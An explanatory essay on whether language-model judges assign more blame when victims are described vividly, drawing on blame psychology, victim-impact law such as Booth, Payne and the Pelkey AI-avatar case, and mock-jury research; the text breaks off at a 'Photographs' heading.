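# Do language model judges assign more blame when victims are described vividly?

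## What the question means and where language models already judge people

A language model judge is a language model asked to give a verdict, score, sanction or award on a case described in text. Such models now help to screen complaints on online platforms, mark written work, and prepare decisions in arbitration and in some courts. They work from descriptions, which can differ a great deal even when the event is the same. One account of an injury may identify the injured person with a single word, while another gives their name, mentions their family and describes the scene. Psychologists have long studied whether such detail influences human jurors. The question is newer for language models, and most of the evidence is indirect.

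A road accident can serve as the running example. The plain version goes like this:

> A driver turned right across a cycle lane after one glance in the mirror and hit a cyclist. The cyclist's left leg broke in two places and healed after five months.

And the vivid version:

> A driver turned right across a cycle lane after one glance in the mirror and hit Helen Doyle, who was riding home to her husband and two young sons. She lay among her scattered shopping and called out the boys' names. Her left leg broke in two places and healed after five months.

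The turn, the glance and the fracture are the same in both texts. The second text adds vividness, meaning concrete, personal or emotional detail that doesn't change the conduct or the harm. The question is whether a model blames the driver more after reading the second text, either by finding fault more often or by giving a higher rating.

It is hard to add vivid details without changing the case. If the shopping lands on a wet road, the driver should have taken more care. If Doyle wears a reflective jacket, the driver had a better chance of seeing her. A sound judge should respond to both details, so a researcher who adds them has changed the case. Even mentioning the two sons is borderline, because they also suffer a loss when their mother cannot walk for months. Vividness is also only one part of victim salience, which is how strongly a description draws attention to the victim. A writer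 can raise salience without emotional words by putting the victim first, writing more about her, or making her the subject of every sentence.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and remedy

We can ask four questions about the driver: whether the turn produced the broken leg (cause), whether the driver has to answer for it (responsibility), whether the driver deserves criticism for it (blame), and what should follow, such as a fine, a driving ban or a damages award (remedy). An answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

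The psychologist Kelly Shaver separated the first three in *Attributions of Responsibility* (1985). Shaver pointed out that a tornado can cause damage without any person being involved, whereas a finding of responsibility is always a moral judgment about a person. In Shaver's account, people who see a bad outcome judge causality, then responsibility, then possible mitigation, before they assign blame. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss a police shooting in which marksmen caused a barrister's death but were not legally responsible for it, because they had fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others. Similarly, a driver who swerved to miss a child and hit Doyle instead would have caused the injury but would hardly be to blame.

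*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the steps in more detail in its path model. Someone notices an event that breaks a norm, decides that a person caused it, and then decides whether that person acted intentionally. If so, blame depends on the person's reasons. If not, it depends on whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). The cyclist case follows the unintentional path. Obligation is settled quickly, since everybody knows that drivers must avoid hitting people, so the argument is about capacity, and specifically whether a second look would have been enough. Malle and colleagues add that blame needs a warrant. People accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why" as a comment on an act, but they expect anyone who blames a person to give grounds that concern that person. The detail about Doyle's sons gives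 no grounds for blaming the driver, who had no way of knowing about them.

Remedies differ from blame because damages compensate for a loss, so the victim's circumstances can properly change the sum. The law also has its own rules on when a victim's story may count. A model may therefore be right to award Doyle more money than it awards "a cyclist". It is much harder to defend a model that is more likely to call the same single glance in the mirror careless when the victim is described vividly.

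### Three routes from description to verdict

If a model blames the driver more in the vivid version, this could have at least three causes, which call for different responses.

The description may add facts about the harm, or lead the reader to infer them. Someone who reads that Doyle called out for her sons may conclude that she was in great pain, or that the accident has upset a household. People tend to assign more blame when the harm is worse. Malle and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Quigley and Tedeschi in which participants recalled a time someone had harmed them. The severity of the harm predicted blame, as did intention and lack of justification. If added or inferred facts explain a model's shift, the model is judging a slightly different case, and whoever wrote the pair is partly at fault.

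Or the description may raise sympathy or esteem for the victim. (In a language model, "sympathy" can only mean a pattern in the answers, whether or not anything lies behind it.) *The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023) uses a theory in which people blame an agent whose behaviour damages a vulnerable "patient", the party acted upon. On that theory the two roles come as a pair, so the more helpless Doyle looks, the more the driver looks like somebody who did something to her.

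Finally, emotion in the text could change how the judge interprets what the driver did, so that "one glance in the mirror" sounds like ordinary driving in the plain version and like negligence in the vivid one. Alicke (2000) holds that biases of this general kind are widespread in ordinary blame and central to its psychology. Malle and colleagues put more weight on the orderly steps, but also accept that emotion and motivation are closely tied to each one. This route is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge, because the model would give proper-looking reasons about mirrors and duty of care without mentioning the shopping.

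Follow-up questions can help distinguish the routes. If a model also rates the injury as worse in the vivid version, that suggests the description raised blame by adding facts about harm. If the injury rating stays the same but the model becomes more certain that the driver could have avoided the collision, the better explanation is that emotion changed how it judged the driver's conduct.

Vivid detail doesn't necessarily increase blame on the driver, because it can also draw attention to what the victim did. Malle and colleagues cite work by Catellani, Alberici and Milesi (2004) on judgments of rape victims. The more people focused on what a victim could have done differently, the more preventable they thought the assault was, and the more they blamed her. Similarly, a longer account of Doyle's ride home gives a reader more details to question, such as the road, the hour and the shopping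 on the handlebars. Xi and Singh, on the other hand, cite experiments by Gray and Wegner in which people cast as victims escaped blame. Research on human judgment therefore offers support for a shift in either direction, and a study that only looks for extra blame on the accused could miss a shift toward the victim.

### Where models judge now

Three kinds of use matter here, and they differ most in who writes the text.

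Moderation of abuse reports is the closest to the cyclist case. A user reports a post or an account, and a model may receive the reported material, the platform's rule and the reporter's statement of what happened. The accused user's side may be missing. The victim often writes the description, wants a sanction, and has reason to write vividly whether or not the complaint is sound. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* that wrong judgments of blame in moderation may also lead to victims being treated as violators.

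Human verdicts on one-sided text give some idea of what to expect. Xi and Singh collected 32,696 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users decide who was in the wrong. Posters drew less blame when their wording presented them as supportive, and more when they used words of dominance. But the study compared different stories rather than varying the wording of the same story. People who write in a domineering way may also have behaved worse, so the correlation can't show whether the wording or the behavior drew the blame.

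A model that grades or scores is given a rubric and a text, and it returns a mark. The person being assessed has usually written the text, such as an essay or a job application, and most of these texts don't involve a victim. The question of vivid victim descriptions arises when the score measures wrongdoing, for example if an employer had a model rank complaints by seriousness.

Yu and colleagues ran a large version of that task. They gave 32 models short cases of harm and asked them to rate the responsibility and the blame of each person in the case as none, low, medium or high. Two psychology experts supplied the human answers, and the researchers kept only the 7,639 questions on which both agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human label 58% of the time, averaged across responsibility and blame, and most models did worse on blame. In the controlled cases, the researchers varied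 what each person intended, knew, was free to do, could prevent and had a duty to prevent. They did not test whether describing the victim more vividly changed the ratings. They based their realistic cases on Reddit posts, which they condensed into short narratives with invented names, probably removing much of the vivid detail. As a baseline, the study shows that models often disagree with people about blame even when the text states the relevant facts.

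Adjudication has the best-documented examples. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles documents-only commercial and construction disputes between two parties, both of whom must opt in. The parties submit position statements, evidence and legal authority, which the AI summarises, and they check the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft. A party's choice of words can therefore affect the decision both when the model processes the submission and when the arbitrator works from the model's account of it.

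The association opened its AI arbitrator to construction cases in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The tool had issued no award by March 2026, according to a law firm's review, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association now reports early results in which construction disputes were resolved 20–25% faster. These disputes seldom centre on an injured person, so the best-known AI arbitrator is a fairly mild test of whether vivid descriptions of victims affect blame.

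Courts come closer to using language models to judge people. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of them had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). These figures are rough, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who would rather not discuss it less likely to.

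Helping to draft a ruling is much closer to giving a verdict than doing legal research is. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes a trial in which six Los Angeles County judges and their research attorneys use Learned Hand, a tool built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Riverside County uses it mainly for research memos in civil and probate matters. The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, but its contract allows live cases and covers two kinds of criminal motion, those to suppress evidence and those for relief after conviction. One judge feared that courts would "get stuck" to the tool's first analysis.

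The text in these cases comes mostly from lawyers and litigants, and increasingly from other models. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI use. A claimant who could once write only "I was hit by a car" can now use AI to file something as vivid as the Helen Doyle version with no extra effort.

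How far a human decision-maker may rely on a model is unsettled. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for over-reliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. A United States court considered a different question, whether a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI in an order could be sued. It held that judicial immunity covered the judge, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026).

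### Reading the numbers

Most of the research on this subject uses a handful of simple measures. The figures below are invented to show how they work.

The two cyclist texts form a matched pair: two versions of one case that differ only in the feature under test. Suppose a researcher writes 200 such pairs about different accidents and asks a model whether the accused is at fault. A verdict flip is a pair in which the answer changes. Say 30 pairs flip towards blame in the vivid version and 10 flip away from it. The model has then changed its verdict in 40 pairs, or 20%. The net shift is 30 minus 10, as a share of all 200 pairs, which is 10%. Both figures are needed. A model with 20 flips each way has a net shift of zero and is still unreliable in one case out of five. (Models can also answer the same text differently on a second run, so an audit has to separate flips from noise.)

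An odds ratio compares the odds of a verdict in two conditions. If the model finds fault in 100 of the 200 plain versions, the odds are 100 to 100, or 1. With the flips above, it finds fault in 120 of the 200 vivid versions, so the odds are 120 to 80, or 1.5, and the odds ratio is also 1.5. The rate of fault findings rises from 50% to 60%, which is 20% more findings, not 50% more. If the model had found fault in 90% of the plain versions, the same odds ratio would have raised the rate to about 93%.

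For ratings, researchers often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary within the groups. Suppose blame on a 100-point scale averages 60 for the plain versions and 64 for the vivid ones. If the standard deviation is 20 points, d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which is small by the usual convention. A model that gives nearly the same rating every time might have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the same 4-point difference would then give a d of 0.8, which counts as large. So a very consistent model can produce a large d even when the driver's rating barely moves.

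## When the law lets a victim's story count

A model may be right to change its answer when the victim's description changes. Courts let some details of a victim's life affect some decisions, and their rules offer a way to tell a sound change from an unsound one.

In road traffic cases in England and Wales, the victim's injury can affect the charge, the sentence and the damages, but not whether the driver was careless. The driver who hit Helen Doyle was careless if the turn fell below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, regardless of her broken leg. Careless driving alone carries no prison term, but since 2022 prosecutors have been able to charge a careless driver who causes a serious injury with a separate offence, which carries up to two years in prison. If Doyle sued, a court would also count her pain, her lost wages and the cost of help with the boys when setting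 damages.

Details about a victim sometimes bear on fault. If Doyle had been a small child on a wobbling bicycle, the driver should have waited. The pattern of a fracture can show how fast a car was going. When a defendant claims that the victim attacked first, US federal rules let the prosecution show that the victim was peaceful. These details count because they are evidence of what happened or of what the defendant could have foreseen.

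### Victim impact evidence in the US Supreme Court

People disagree most about the role of a victim's story in sentencing, and they usually argue about victim impact statements, which describe to a court what a crime did to the victim or the victim's family. The US Supreme Court banned these statements from death penalty hearings in 1987 and allowed most of them again in 1991.

The first case began with the murder of Irvin and Rose Bronstein, aged 78 and 75, in their Baltimore home. Their neighbour John Booth and an accomplice had robbed them for drug money. Maryland law required a victim impact statement, so an official interviewed four relatives and wrote one. It covered the couple's 53-year marriage, how Rose taught herself bridge in her seventies, and more than a thousand sympathy cards. The son thought his parents had been "butchered like animals", and the daughter could no longer look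 at kitchen knives. Booth's lawyer tried to keep the statement out. When that failed, the lawyer asked the prosecutor to read it aloud, fearing that the relatives would inflame the jury more in person. The jury sentenced Booth to death for killing Irvin and to life in prison for killing Rose.

In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, barred victim impact statements from being presented to a jury deciding on a death sentence. Justice Lewis Powell gave several reasons. Killers often know nothing about a victim's family, so the family's grief may have no connection with their blameworthiness. A defendant's life could depend on whether the victim left relatives and how well they describe their grief. The statements also imply that killing an admired person deserves more punishment than killing someone less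 admired. And a defendant can hardly prove that a victim's daughter slept better than she claimed, while attacking the victim's character would turn the hearing into a "mini-trial" about the victim.

Powell limited this to death penalty cases, and accepted that the foreseeable consequences of a crime may matter in other criminal and civil cases. The dissenters thought they should matter in capital cases too. Justice Byron White compared two drivers who recklessly run the same red light, one of whom kills a pedestrian. He argued that most people would punish that driver much more. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the similar example of a driver doing 60 miles an hour on a residential street, who may lose a licence if nobody is hurt and go to jail if somebody dies. Scalia conceded that the driver's moral guilt is the same either way, but argued that the law punishes harm as well as guilt. That is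 a reason for a heavier sentence, but not for thinking that the unlucky driver drove worse.

Two years later the Court extended the ban to a prosecutor's speech. The victim, Richard Haynes, was unemployed, about 31, and had a history of mental illness. He called himself "Reverend Minister" and carried Bibles, rosary beads and religious tracts. Demetrius Gathers and some companions beat him in a park and scattered his papers while looking for something to steal. Gathers later stabbed him to death. At sentencing the prosecutor read the jury a long prayer from one of the tracts, about being a good sport in the game of life, and pointed to Haynes's voter registration card as a sign that he believed in his community.

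In *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), the Court upheld a state ruling against the death sentence, again by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan accepted that the prosecutor could talk about the scattering of the papers, because Gathers had done that, but not about their contents. Gathers had spent no more than a minute on the papers, on a dark path at night, and had almost certainly read nothing. Brennan's reasoning gives a workable test for matched pairs about blame, which is whether the accused could have known the detail at the time, as with Doyle's reflective jacket but not her sons' names.

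The Court reversed itself in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). A jury had convicted Pervis Payne of stabbing Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter Lacie to death, and of trying to murder Charisse's three-year-old son Nicholas. At the sentencing hearing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist spoke in his favour. The prosecution asked Nicholas's grandmother one question about how the murders had affected the boy, and she answered that he cried for his mother and sister. The prosecutor then reminded the jury that Charisse would never again kiss Nicholas good night or sing him a lullaby, and the jury sentenced Payne to death.

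Six justices upheld the sentence. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts have always used harm to grade offences and set sentences, and that victim impact evidence is just another way to show it. He argued that since defendants may offer almost any evidence in their own favour, the prosecution should be able to show something of the life that the crime ended. He also wrote that the evidence is meant to show each victim's "uniqueness as an individual human being", not to rank victims. His example was Haynes, whom most people might not have considered a significant contributor to society. The ruling allows states to admit such evidence but does not require them to.

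Rehnquist went further than Scalia had in the earlier dissent, writing that a state may think jurors need evidence of the specific harm to assess a defendant's "moral culpability and blameworthiness". Justice David Souter explained that harm could bear on blame because every murderer knows the victim is a unique person who probably has family or friends, so their suffering is a foreseeable result of the choice to kill. That is a good reason to let a jury hear about the family, but it doesn't justify treating two cases differently when they differ only in how the victim is described. Drivers know that any cyclist may have children at home, whether or not the accident report mentions them. If the risk to a family adds to the driver's blame, it should add the same amount in the plain version and the vivid one.

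*Payne* left part of the old ban in place, because no relative had told Payne's jury what sentence to impose. In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), the prosecution asked three of the victims' relatives to recommend a sentence for Shaun Bosse, whom a jury had convicted of murdering Katrina Griffin and her two children. All three recommended death, and the jury agreed. Oklahoma's highest criminal court saw no error, reasoning that *Payne* had overruled all of *Booth*. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment because only it can overrule its own precedents. In a death penalty case, relatives may therefore describe their loss, but they may not characterise the crime or the defendant or ask for a particular sentence. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, added that the Court had not decided whether the remaining ban was correct.

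### Unfair prejudice

US courts have a more general rule for evidence that moves people too much. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when certain dangers, including unfair prejudice, substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove a point that matters. Because the dangers must outweigh that value substantially, the rule favours letting evidence in. All good evidence against someone is prejudicial in the everyday sense, but under the official notes to the rule, prejudice is unfair when the evidence has an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one.

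Whether a detail about a victim is proper evidence depends on the question it is offered to answer. Suppose Doyle sues for damages and wants the jury to hear that she called out her sons' names. The jury has to put a value on her pain, and her cries are evidence of it, so a judge might well allow them. If the only dispute is whether the driver should have looked twice, the cries prove nothing about that, and a judge can exclude them as irrelevant without weighing their value as evidence against the risk of prejudice.

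The rule depends on a judge who sees the material first and keeps some of it from the jury. When a language model reads a whole complaint or case file, usually nobody has screened it first. Human judges who sit without a jury have a similar problem, because they have to disregard what they have already read. Most of the federal rules of evidence, including this one, don't apply at sentencing.

The Constitution sets an outer limit that is much harder to reach. In *Payne*, Rehnquist noted that the Due Process Clause still offers defendants relief if evidence is so unduly prejudicial that it makes the trial fundamentally unfair. Thirty-four years later, that remark was decisive in a case about a different kind of personal detail. An Oklahoma jury had convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death. According to *Case Summary* (Dixon, 2025), her boyfriend had confessed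 to the killing but denied that she took part. Prosecutors spent much of the trial on her sex life and her failings as a wife and mother, and later conceded that much of this was irrelevant.

A federal appeals court turned Andrew down because it thought the Supreme Court had never established a general rule against such evidence. In *Andrew v. White* (2025), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that *Payne* had established one, and sent the case back without deciding whether her trial had been unfair. Here the details concerned the accused rather than the victim, and they could have affected the finding of guilt as well as the sentence. A dissenting state judge, quoted in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Grants Relief in Oklahoma Death Penalty Case*, thought their only purpose was to show "a bad wife, a bad mother, and a bad woman".

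The problem is less fraught in England and Wales, partly because judges do the sentencing and there is no death penalty. The Sentencing Act 2020 requires judges to assess how serious an offence is from the offender's culpability and the harm that the offence caused, was meant to cause or might foreseeably have caused. Victims may describe the effects on them in a "victim personal statement". Under the courts' practice directions, the judge takes those effects into account but needs proper evidence of them, which the defence must see in advance. The judge ignores any opinion about the right sentence, and may not assume unproven effects unless they follow from the nature of the offence. A judge who read the vivid version of the cyclist case could therefore infer that a leg broken in two places hurt a great deal, but not that the two boys were traumatised just because their mother had called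 for them.

### Cassell and Bandes on impact statements

Legal scholars still disagree about whether victim impact statements do more good than harm. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge who has represented many crime victims, supports them in *In Defense of Victim Impact Statements* (2009). He argues first that they give the sentencing judge or jury information about the real harm. He adds that speaking may help victims recover, that offenders may come to understand what they did, and that sentencing looks fairer when the victim has a say alongside the state and the defendant.

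Susan Bandes, a law professor who studies emotion in law, made a well-known case against victim impact statements in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996). Bandes argues that in death penalty cases these statements tend to produce emotions, such as hatred and a wish for vengeance, that make it harder for jurors to take in the defendant's story. Bandes doesn't want to remove emotion from the courtroom altogether, and doubts that anyone could. Bandes also thinks the statements encourage jurors to compare the worth of victims, so that a killer's fate may depend on how respectable or well loved the victim was.

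Critics point out that jurors in a murder case already know that somebody died horribly, so a victim impact statement gives them little except feeling. Defenders reply that jurors learn at trial how the victim died but much less about what happened to the family afterwards. The Bronstein statement supports the defenders, because a jury would not have learned from the evidence about the killing that the son woke at four every morning. Cassell also doubts that the statements make sentences much harsher, which experiments can test.

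Defenders' second reply answers the objection that some relatives are more eloquent than others. White pointed out in his *Booth* dissent that prosecutors and witnesses differ in skill too, and courts accept that. Relatives who plead for a defendant also vary in skill, and courts accept that too. Critics answer that the victim's story and the defendant's are not on the same footing, because the hearing exists to decide what the state will do to the defendant. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in his *Payne* dissent that the victim is not on trial, so the victim's character can make the crime neither better nor worse. Bandes accepts that victims need to tell their stories, but questions whether a hearing on somebody's punishment is the right place.

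The critics seem right that a decision shouldn't depend on the victim's perceived worth or the speaker's eloquence, and the defenders seem right that victims' statements can provide information about harm. The information argument matters most for a language model judge, because the benefits to victims, and to offenders who listen, don't require the model to change its decision. New facts about harm may properly change a sentence or an award, but a better-written version of the same facts should not. Neither Cassell's argument nor Rehnquist's gives a reason to find the driver more careless because the harm is described better.

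### The Christopher Pelkey video

A recent Arizona case shows how far the telling of a victim's story can now go. In November 2021, Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, got out of his truck at a red light and walked towards Gabriel Horcasitas's car. Horcasitas shot and killed him. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

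Judge Todd Lang held the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reported that nearly 50 people had sent written statements and 10 spoke. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video of an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressing the court. The video opened with a disclosure that AI had recreated him from his picture and voice. Wales had written the script, which had him forgive Horcasitas and say that in another life they "probably could have been friends" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

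Lang said that he loved the video and found the forgiveness genuine. According to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), he remarked that the family had demanded the maximum but he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". The prosecution had asked for nine years, but Lang then imposed the maximum of ten and a half.

Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours. The lawyer agreed that victims have an "unfettered right" to give their views (Michigan Public, 2025) and disputed only how far the judge had relied on the video. The state and the family argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

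On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026), by the lawyer Evan Brown, the court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented what his sister imagined as though it came from him. The opening disclosure didn't fix that. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but found that Lang had relied on it and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. They contrasted the case with an earlier one, described in Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), in which a judge had seen photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit of what is acceptable, but they showed something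 that had happened.

The court objected mainly to attributing words to a dead man that he never said, so the ruling is narrower than headlines about "undue emotional weight" suggest. Wales may still deliver the same message herself, and she told Gault she plans to read it aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. The case is also not good evidence that vivid portrayals of victims lead to harsher sentences, because the likeness offered forgiveness, the family wanted the maximum, and Lang had dozens of other statements to consider.

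A language model given only a transcript would have the words under Pelkey's name, without the face and voice that reminded everyone in the courtroom that they were watching something unusual. Unless the transcript was clearly labeled, the attribution problem would be worse than it was in the courtroom.

Specific rules have been slow to appear. A lawyer for the family told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Copper Courier, that Arizona lets victims make their statements in any digital format. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a federal judicial panel approved a draft measure on AI-generated evidence in May 2025, but the measure concerned trials, not sentencing. The Arizona opinion was the state's first on using an AI-generated depiction of a victim as impact evidence.

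### Which details may count

The table below applies these rules to four kinds of detail. The law varies from place to place, so the entries describe the usual position. The last column extends the courts' reasoning to moderation by platforms, which write their own rules.

| Detail about the victim | Fault | Sentence | Damages | Moderation sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of injury | Seldom: only as evidence of what happened, or where the offence requires a serious injury | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the platform's rule grades sanctions by harm |
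| Dependants | Only if the accused knew, or should have known, and ought to have acted differently | Disputed: US states may allow it, and English judges need evidence of the effect | Yes, for losses that the law compensates, such as care or income | Only if the post targeted them, for example by threatening a child |
| Character | Seldom: for example, a peaceable nature when the accused claims self-defence | Disputed: US states may allow it to show an individual life, but not to rank victims | Only where it bears on the loss, such as reputation in a libel case | No |
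| Manner of telling | No | No, although courts tolerate a good deal of emotion in statements | No | No |

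## What mock-jury experiments found about vivid victims

Psychologists usually use mock juries to test whether victim impact statements make sentences much harsher, which Cassell doubts. Volunteers read or watch a trial, and researchers randomly choose some of them to also receive an extra item, such as a statement from the victim's father. Everyone then decides the case. Because the choice is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the extra item, though it could come from either the facts in the statement or the feeling in it.

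US courts hear victim impact statements after conviction, so in most experiments on them, mock jurors choose a sentence, which measures punishment rather than blame. Evidence about blame comes mainly from experiments with photographs or reworded testimony, and from a few in which people rated fault or reached a verdict after hearing from the victim's side.

### Statements at sentencing

Paternoster and Deise (2011), in *Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, showed a video of the sentencing stage of a real capital trial to 135 people who could have served on such a jury. Just over half saw the whole video, and the rest saw a version without the victim impact evidence. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *STUDIES*, 62.5% of those who saw the evidence would have imposed a death sentence, compared with 17.5% of those who did not, an odds ratio of almost 8.

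The two groups had different information, though. People who saw the evidence thought the family had suffered more and was coping less well, which is the kind of thing Rehnquist wanted juries to learn. They also felt angrier and more vengeful towards the offender and more sympathetic towards the victim, and Paternoster and Deise traced part of the effect to sympathy and empathy. Viewers were more likely to think an execution would help the family recover, which is a reason for a death sentence that is unrelated to how much the defendant was to blame.

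The kind of emotion seems to matter. In *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues (2017) showed the sentencing stage of a capital trial to 581 "death-qualified" participants, meaning people whose views on the death penalty would not keep them off the jury. Some saw an angry victim impact statement, some a sad one and some none. Only the angry statement led to more death sentences. Participants who became angry during the trial were more likely to choose death, while those who became sad were not. Those who saw the angry statement also gave less weight to mitigating evidence, meaning evidence for a lighter sentence.

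Statements from real capital trials expressed more sadness than anger and used no more emotional language than newspapers or novels, according to an analysis described in Palo Alto University's *Letting them speak*. Witnesses mentioned the defendant in about a third of the transcripts, and rarely asked for vengeance or a particular punishment. But Schweitzer and colleagues quote a Texas woman who promised to haunt her relatives' killer until his execution and then celebrate at his funeral. A judge applying *Bosse* might well stop a speech like that, so existing rules may exclude some of the most influential statements.

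In *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions*, West, Boppre and colleagues (2019) compared the influence of impact statements with that of the strength of the case. Mock jurors heard a statement about the loss of the victim, a statement about what the defendant's execution would mean to others, both, or neither. The researchers also made either the aggravating or the mitigating evidence stronger. Neither type of statement had much influence on the jurors' decisions, whereas the strength of the evidence and the jurors' opinion of the defendant predicted them well. Even a small influence can still decide a close case.

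Kunst and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions*, reviewed 31 experiments and five studies of real case files. The review describes the studies in words and doesn't calculate a pooled effect, though later writers have called it a meta-analysis. Kunst and colleagues concluded that it is too early to say whether victim impact statements have a systematic impact. Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions*, report the number of experiments behind that conclusion that did and didn't find an effect. Seven of the 24 death penalty experiments found more death sentences when jurors heard a statement, and 17 found no effect. Outside death penalty cases, five of seven sentencing experiments found harsher sentences. Only three experiments measured judgments of guilt.

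Seventeen null results out of 24 are weak evidence against an effect, because many experiments in this field are too small to find one. In *Who is the Victim Anyway?*, for example, McGowan and Myers (2004) divided 120 people among four conditions, about 30 in each: no statement, or a statement from a close relative, from an unrelated bystander, or from a bystander who routinely dealt with such trauma. If a statement raised the share of people choosing a death sentence from 30% to 45%, an experiment comparing two groups of 30 would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. If statements had no effect, chance would produce a significant increase in about one experiment in 40. Seven out of 24 is far more than chance would explain, unless researchers left a great many null results unpublished. A modest effect that appears in some cases and not others fits the count better than a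 large effect or none.

Dufour (2021), in *The Impact of Victim Impact Statements*, examined 1,332 sentencing rulings by Canadian judges and found that victim impact statements did not lengthen custodial sentences overall. The statements were more common when the crime was more severe, which makes real cases hard to interpret. Skorinko and colleagues cite a later study of more than 1,000 decisions in which the number of statements and the way victims delivered them were associated with longer sentences. The association with the number of statements may arise because worse crimes bring more relatives to court.

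### Statements and blame

Skorinko and colleagues addressed blame more directly in four experiments, asking participants about fault as well as the sentence or verdict. All participants read a victim impact statement, and the researchers varied how much impact it described. In the three murder experiments, the statements came from the victim's fiancée and father. In the low-impact version, the father was devastated and had trouble keeping up at work. In the high-impact version, he described how the murder had affected his and his wife's work and mental health, and said that he would never get over it. The fourth experiment used an armed robbery case, and the statement came from the injured victim.

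In the first three experiments, participants rated the defendant's fault, blameworthiness and responsibility on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a culpability score. In the last experiment, participants rated only responsibility, on a five-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Culpability, low to high impact | Decision, low to high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Murder | 181 | 6.05 to 6.31 | Death sentence: no significant difference |
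| 2. Armed robbery | 233 | 4.01 to 4.56 | Guilty verdict: 27% to 46% |
| 3. Murder | 227 | No significant difference | Death sentence: 30% to 43% |
| 4. Murder | 153 | No significant difference (responsibility only) | Death sentence: 25% to 41% |

Culpability ratings rose in two of the four experiments, with an effect size d of just under 0.3 each time. Both results are weak and only just pass the usual significance test, since chance alone would produce gaps that large about 4% and 5% of the time if the statements made no difference. Experiments 1, 3 and 4 used the same murder and the same statements, but the first found a shift in blame and not in sentences, while the other two found a shift only in sentences. The researchers have no strong explanation for the difference between the first and third.

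A ceiling effect may account for some of it. The murder defendants had already been convicted, so most people rated them near the top of the culpability scale, leaving little room for higher ratings. The choice between a life sentence and a death sentence could still shift considerably. In the robbery case, the defendant's guilt was still undecided and culpability ratings averaged around 4.

In the robbery experiment, the most interesting one here, the more detailed victim impact statement raised guilty verdicts by 19 percentage points (an odds ratio of 2.3), well beyond what chance would usually produce. In that statement, the victim described expecting to die, lasting pain and fear, and a medical career on hold. These details are little evidence that the defendant committed the robbery. The design is unrealistic for a courtroom, because a real criminal jury wouldn't normally hear an impact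 statement before its verdict. It matches an abuse report much better, because there the victim's account of the harm and the question of fault arrive in the same message.

In that experiment, the vivid statement reduced empathy for the defendant from 3.73 to 3.04 on a seven-point scale, and people found it harder to see the case from the defendant's side. It didn't increase empathy for the victim.

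In an experiment by Matsuo and Itoh (2016), vivid evidence also raised convictions. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) describes how 112 Japanese students read the same murder trial transcript, with or without emotional testimony from the victim's father and with or without gruesome photographs. Of the students who got neither, 46% convicted. The testimony raised convictions more than the photographs did.

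### Photographs

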